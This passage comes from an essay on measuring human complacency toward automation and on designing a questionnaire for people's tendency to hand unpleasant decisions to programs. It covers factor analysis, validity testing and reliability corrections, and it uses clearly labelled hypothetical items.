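The evidence for the original factors was weak too. They came from 139 students answering 20 items, or about seven people per item. Costello and Osborne found in 2005 that factor analyses with five people per item recovered the correct grouping only 40% of the time, compared with 70% for twenty people per item. When Merritt's team gave the old items to a larger sample, the four-factor model fitted badly (a comparative fit index of 0.71), and so did a single factor (0.76). Alphas for reliance, trust and safety fell from 0.85–0.95 in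 1993 to 0.34–0.39. The comparison is a little unfair to the old scale, because the 1993 article printed only 12 of its items and the team could not obtain the others.

### Ten new items

Merritt and her colleagues defined complacency as occurring when a person who is supposed to monitor an automated system does so inadequately for the task and performs worse as a result. Earlier experiments had found it mainly when people had several things to do at once, so the team mentioned being busy in many of the items. They suspected that otherwise nearly everyone would claim to monitor carefully. They also avoided naming particular devices so that the items would not go out of date.

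One researcher wrote most of the items and stopped when new ones began to repeat earlier ones. The resulting pool of ten left little room for discarding bad items, and the team kept them all. They then paid 500 people on an online platform $0.50 each to answer 60 questions. They removed 16 people whose answers looked careless and nine whose combinations of answers were extreme, which left 475.

The researchers split this sample at random. An exploratory factor analysis of 239 people produced two factors, and a confirmatory analysis of the other 236 supported them, with a comparative fit index of 0.92. Five items, such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload", concern using automation to reduce one's workload. The other five, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time", concern monitoring. A high monitoring score therefore means a person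 is less willing to monitor.

| | Workload items | Monitoring items |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Mean correlation between items | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the old scale | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with propensity to trust machines | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with expecting automation to perform perfectly | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The two subscales correlated at only 0.14, so people who like handing work to machines are hardly more likely than others to neglect the machines afterwards. Merritt and her colleagues recommend treating the subscales as separate scales. Alpha alone would not have revealed the split, because alpha for all ten items, calculated from the published correlations, is an adequate 0.76.

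The workload items correlate considerably with a general readiness to trust machines, much as the old scale did. The monitoring items hardly correlate with it, so they measure something that trust questionnaires leave out.

### Predicting an imaginary response

To test criterion validity, the team asked the same people to imagine being very busy in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. For each, participants said how often they would monitor the automation, from "never" to "constantly". People who scored high on the monitoring items said they would monitor less, with a correlation of −0.38. The article's abstract gives −0.42, which is a regression coefficient. The workload items were unrelated to the answers.

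The monitoring items also had incremental validity. The old scale, propensity to trust, the perfect automation schema, a liking for multitasking, and the workload items together explained 6% of the differences in how much people said they would monitor. Adding the monitoring items raised this to 16%.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the predictor and the outcome are almost the same question. One monitoring item is about whether respondents are likely to watch automation carefully for errors when they have a lot to do. The outcome is how often they would watch a self-driving car when they have a lot to do. People who want to be consistent, or to seem responsible, will give matching answers. A trust scale was therefore unlikely to predict the outcome as well.

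Imaginary situations are a weak criterion for other reasons too. Few respondents are likely to have used a passenger jet's autopilot, so they had to guess what they would do. They could also imagine watching it without neglecting anything else, whereas a real pilot who watches one display has to look away from another. Merritt and her colleagues acknowledge that people might monitor more when the danger is real, which would leave fewer differences between people for a questionnaire to predict. They recommend behavioural tests, for example with eye tracking.

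### Following wrong directions

*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) reports a test of this kind. In an online experiment, 90 people chose the faster of two routes on a map 19 times, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI. Four recommendations were wrong, which participants could detect by checking whether the road closure or accident was on the original route. They followed 80% of the right recommendations and 46% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they answered the ten items in a German translation, with "AI" in place of "automation".

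The two factors appeared again, with alphas of 0.85 and 0.83. But neither subscale correlated significantly with how often participants followed the wrong recommendations. A study of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, so a strong relation is unlikely, though the study could have missed a weak one.

Some features of the experiment made it harder for the scale to predict behaviour. Participants had no second task and no time limit, although the items are about being busy. The measure of behaviour was crude, because four wrong recommendations allowed only five possible scores. Half the participants saw a short explanation with each recommendation, which may also have hidden a weak relation between the workload items and behaviour. This half agreed less with the items than the others did, but followed wrong recommendations about 25 percentage points more often.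 These opposite shifts would lower the overall correlation by about 0.1, even if the items and behaviour were positively related within each half.

Still, the result is a warning for anyone planning a buckpassing scale. At the end, 88% of participants denied trusting the AI blindly, although on average they had followed nearly half of its mistakes. Those who admitted blind trust also scored higher on the monitoring items. Questionnaire scores therefore matched people's descriptions of themselves but not their actual behavior.

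The shift in the workload scores is also a problem, because a score for a disposition should not depend much on whether a person has just read explanations about road closures. The researchers call this sensitivity to context an important finding. It suggests giving such a questionnaire well before the task, so that the task cannot influence the answers.

### Handing over work because one is busy

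Of all the items in the two complacency scales, the five on workload come closest to buckpassing, because they too are about handing something over. One is that when there is a lot to do, "it makes sense to delegate a task to automation". Another is that the respondent would let an automated system handle some tasks if life were busy.

Handing over work because you are busy is different from handing over a decision because you want to avoid making it. For example, Omar, a manager, has sixty applications to get through by Friday and lets a program reject forty of them. He doesn't mind rejecting people, and in a quiet month he would do it himself. Ruth would leave even the last rejection to the program on an afternoon when she had nothing else to do. The workload items describe only Omar. They are also about tasks rather than decisions, and most of the tasks people hand to machines when they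 are busy involve no choice they would want to escape.

Ruth would probably agree with these items, but so would nearly everybody. Average scores on them ranged from 3.8 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. It is hard to disagree that automation should ease people's workload, so such items can't do much to distinguish people. Cardona-Isaza and colleagues quote an item from the Melbourne questionnaire about letting the other person decide when either could. Unlike the automation items, it gives no reason for handing over the decision, so a busy person and a reluctant one could both agree with it.

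The workload items seem to have more to do with Daniel's motive than with Ruth's. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, participants who found the AI useful scored considerably higher on them (a standardised coefficient of 0.50). Merritt and her colleagues suggest that the items may predict whether people switch an automated system on when they have the choice. If so, a study of buckpassing could use them as a control, to identify people who delegate because they are short of time.

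### Other scales that come close

There appears to be no validated scale of buckpassing towards automation or AI. Mei and colleagues used the general Melbourne items, which do not mention machines. Tao and colleagues measured the outsourcing of creative work, and Milella and Cabitza say that their study of deference to AI does not fully validate a new scale.

Some recent questionnaires measure related behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how competently people use generative AI, describes a scale by Hou and colleagues on how people rely on AI while solving problems, which distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Buckpassers might well use AI thoughtlessly, but people might also do so because they are bored. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* separates dependent from autonomous offloading, and describes its items as preliminary.

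*Who lets AI take over*, by Beyahi, Xu and Ali, analyses a survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries on their willingness to let AI act as a companion, mental health adviser, doctor or children's teacher. But most people who would accept an AI doctor would not be handing over a decision of their own.

### Writing items that name the system and the motive

The buckpassing scale described below is a proposed design, and all its items and figures are invented.

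The definition of buckpassing would be the tendency to leave decisions to an automated system to avoid making them. Each item should therefore concern a decision that respondents would otherwise have to make themselves, and mention a program and a reason connected with avoidance. The table shows how Ruth, Daniel and Omar might respond to five draft items.

| Draft item | Ruth | Daniel | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
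| I leave some decisions to a program. | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Programs usually choose better than I do. | Unsure | Agrees | Unsure |
| When I am short of time, I let a program choose. | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| I let a program choose so that I don't have to be the one who decided. | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| It is a relief when a program makes a choice I would have had to answer for. | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |

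Only the last two items separate Ruth from the others. The fourth is weak because it combines a behaviour with a motive. Daniel disagrees with it because he has a different motive, while a person who never uses such programs disagrees because she has nothing to explain. The researcher could deal with this by first asking how often respondents leave decisions to a program, then separately analysing those who never do.

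The fourth item also requires people to know why they delegate and to admit it. The fifth is about a feeling instead of a cause, which may be easier to report truthfully, and relief sounds less blameworthy than evasion. But a conscientious manager may feel relieved whenever somebody else takes on a hard decision, without ever arranging for it. A good scale would probably need both kinds of item, and it would have to be checked whether they form one factor.

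About 24 draft items would leave enough room to drop the bad ones. Some should describe what the respondent would do without the program, such as asking a colleague to choose. A few should be reverse-worded, although the dependence scales showed that such items often fail for reasons unrelated to their content.

### Expert review and a pilot

Experts can remove unsuitable items before anyone collects data. For *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration*, five experts rated the relevance of each item on a four-point scale, and the researchers required a content validity index above 0.80. This index is usually the share of experts who give an item one of the two highest ratings. By that definition, high ratings from four of the five experts give an item exactly 0.80, so it needs them from all five to pass.

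Relevance ratings would not be enough for buckpassing, because an expert could reasonably rate an item about trust, such as "Programs usually choose better than I do", as relevant to why people hand over decisions. A stricter test would mix the draft buckpassing items with items on trust, dependence and workload, and ask experts to sort them without knowing which were which. If two of five experts put a draft item under trust, the researcher should rewrite it or drop it.

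A pilot with ordinary respondents catches different problems from an expert review. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, four experts reviewed the draft items, and then 30 graduate students read them to find ambiguous wording. Each scale started with six to eight items and ended with four. For a buckpassing scale, the most useful pilot question would be which program and which decision the respondent had in mind, because someone who pictures a satnav and someone who pictures a program for dismissing staff are not really answering the same item.

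### Separate samples for exploring and confirming

At twenty people per item, an exploratory factor analysis of 24 draft items would need 480 people. The researcher would look for a factor on which the avoidance items load strongly and any stray items about accuracy or time do not. She would keep perhaps eight items, then test this grouping in a new sample.

Merritt's team split a single sample, exploring the factors in one half and confirming them in the other. That is better than running both analyses on the same people, as Tao and colleagues did, but both halves came from the same website in the same period, so anything unusual about those respondents would appear in both. Hou and colleagues went further in *Beyond AI Literacy*, exploring the factors in 800 responses, confirming them in 730 others, and confirming them again in 1,173 responses from a different problem-solving activity.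 For a buckpassing scale, the second confirmation could use employees if the first two samples were students.

A published checklist covers most of the steps up to this point. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* page applies its 13 criteria to a trust questionnaire by Moritz Körber. The criteria include a definition of what is being measured, at least ten respondents per initial item, and a second test of the factor structure. Körber's questionnaire meets eight of the 13. It had too few respondents for its initial items and no second test of its factor structure, among other shortcomings.

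The revised complacency scale would do much better on this checklist, since Merritt's team met nearly all of the criteria, but the scale's scores did not predict who would follow wrong directions. For validity, the checklist requires researchers only to report some test, and a correlation with another questionnaire is enough, so a scale could score 100% without ever having predicted what people do.

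### Testing the new scale against existing ones

The respondents in the confirmation sample would also answer the five workload items and questionnaires on trust, AI dependence and general buckpassing. To keep the survey short, the researcher could measure trust with a three-item scale by McGrath and colleagues. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports that scores on this scale varied with how trustworthy a system was and predicted the intention to rely on it.

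Suppose the new scale has a correlation of 0.50 with the Melbourne buckpassing subscale. Before interpreting this figure, the researcher would correct it for measurement error, in the same way as the Portuguese correlation between buckpassing and procrastination. The correction assumes that chance influences, such as a misread item or a bad mood, affect the two scales independently and so only weaken the correlation. It uses each scale's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from the tendency the scale measures.

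Suppose the reliability is 0.81 for the Melbourne subscale, the alpha Mei and colleagues found, and 0.85 for the new scale. The square root of 0.81 × 0.85 is 0.83. Even if the two scales measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would be expected to reach only 0.83. Dividing by this maximum gives the corrected correlation:

0.50 / 0.83 ≈ 0.60

Squaring 0.60 gives 0.36, so the two tendencies would share 36% of their variance. This would be good evidence that the new scale is related to the old one, as expected if both concern avoiding decisions, but does not merely repeat it. With 400 respondents, the corrected figure would be uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, which does not affect that conclusion. For comparison, the corrected Portuguese figure was 0.84.

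The result would not show what the remaining 64% consists of. It could be a specific willingness to let machines take the blame, but it could also be trust in technology, experience with chatbots, or a habit of agreeing with statements about programs. A corrected correlation of 0.60 with trust would be much less welcome than the same figure for general buckpassing, because it would suggest that many high scorers resemble Daniel. The workload items already have this problem, since their correlation with propensity to trust is 0.56 before correction and 0.65 after.

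The correction also doesn't remove every error. If people answer both questionnaires in one sitting, the same bad mood may affect both and strengthen the correlation instead of weakening it. A mood that lasts through a whole questionnaire also makes its items agree with one another, which raises alpha as if the mood were part of the tendency. If each scale's reliability from month to month were only 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71.

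The formula can give impossible results when scales are very unreliable. When Merritt's team tested the old complacency scale, its reliance and trust subscales had a correlation of 0.48 and alphas of 0.39 and 0.38. The correction gives 1.25, although no correlation can exceed 1. Subscales with alphas that low provide little evidence about whether reliance and trust are different things. A researcher would do better to improve the items than to correct for their unreliability.

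### A real decision as the criterion

The next step would be to test whether the scores predict delegation. Lau and colleagues used their fact-checking task to test a questionnaire on AI use against behaviour. The experiments on donations and bonuses are better models for buckpassing, because those decisions had consequences for somebody else.

Participants would fill in the questionnaires at least a week before making ten real decisions, such as which of two people loses a bonus. They could leave any of these decisions to a program. Ten decisions would be much better than one, since a single choice depends heavily on chance. The researcher would tell participants how often the program is right, to make it harder for them to talk themselves into a high opinion of it.

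Two further variations would help to separate the motives. Half of the decisions could be pleasant, such as who receives an extra bonus, and half of the participants could be given a second task to keep them busy. If the scales work as intended, participants who score high on the workload items should delegate more, but mainly if they are busy, and those who score high on trust should delegate more decisions of every kind. Those who score high on buckpassing should delegate more of the unpleasant decisions, even if they have nothing else to do.

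The analysis would first predict delegation from trust, dependence, general buckpassing and the workload items, and then add the new scale. If the scale explained a further two percentage points of the variation in delegation between participants, a study would need roughly 350 to 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it added nothing to the general buckpassing items, researchers would not need a separate scale and could keep using the Melbourne questionnaire, perhaps with "or a program" added after "others".

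### Retesting and translation

Buckpassing towards machines counts as a disposition only if it persists over time. To test this, the researcher would give the scale to the same people again after a month or two. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports a retest reliability of 0.87 for Goh and colleagues' scale of dependence on generative AI, which is high. A lower figure for buckpassing would not necessarily be a failure, since conflict theory predicts that buckpassing varies with stress.

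Retests will also have to continue for longer than with most questionnaires, because automated systems change. Someone who thought of a satnav in the first year might, by the third, think of an agent that answers her email. Her score could rise because she can hand over more decisions, even if her dislike of deciding hasn't changed.

Comparing countries would require translating the questionnaire, then having a second translator put it back into the original language to reveal changes in meaning. Measurement invariance would also have to be tested before averages were compared. One difficulty with the Melbourne questionnaire is that people may leave decisions to others out of politeness. Naming a program in the items might remove this difficulty, since nobody defers to a program to be polite.

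Scores on a buckpassing scale may also depend on local customs and on access to automated systems. Where refusing someone openly causes great offence, a manager may let a program do it to spare the applicant's feelings as well as her own, and so agree with every item about relief. Where few employers use such programs, people may disagree with the items because they have never had the opportunity. A survey as large as the one Beyahi and colleagues analysed could show how scores vary across 35 countries. To interpret the differences, researchers would also have to ask who has access to such a program, and whom people leave their decisions to when they have none.
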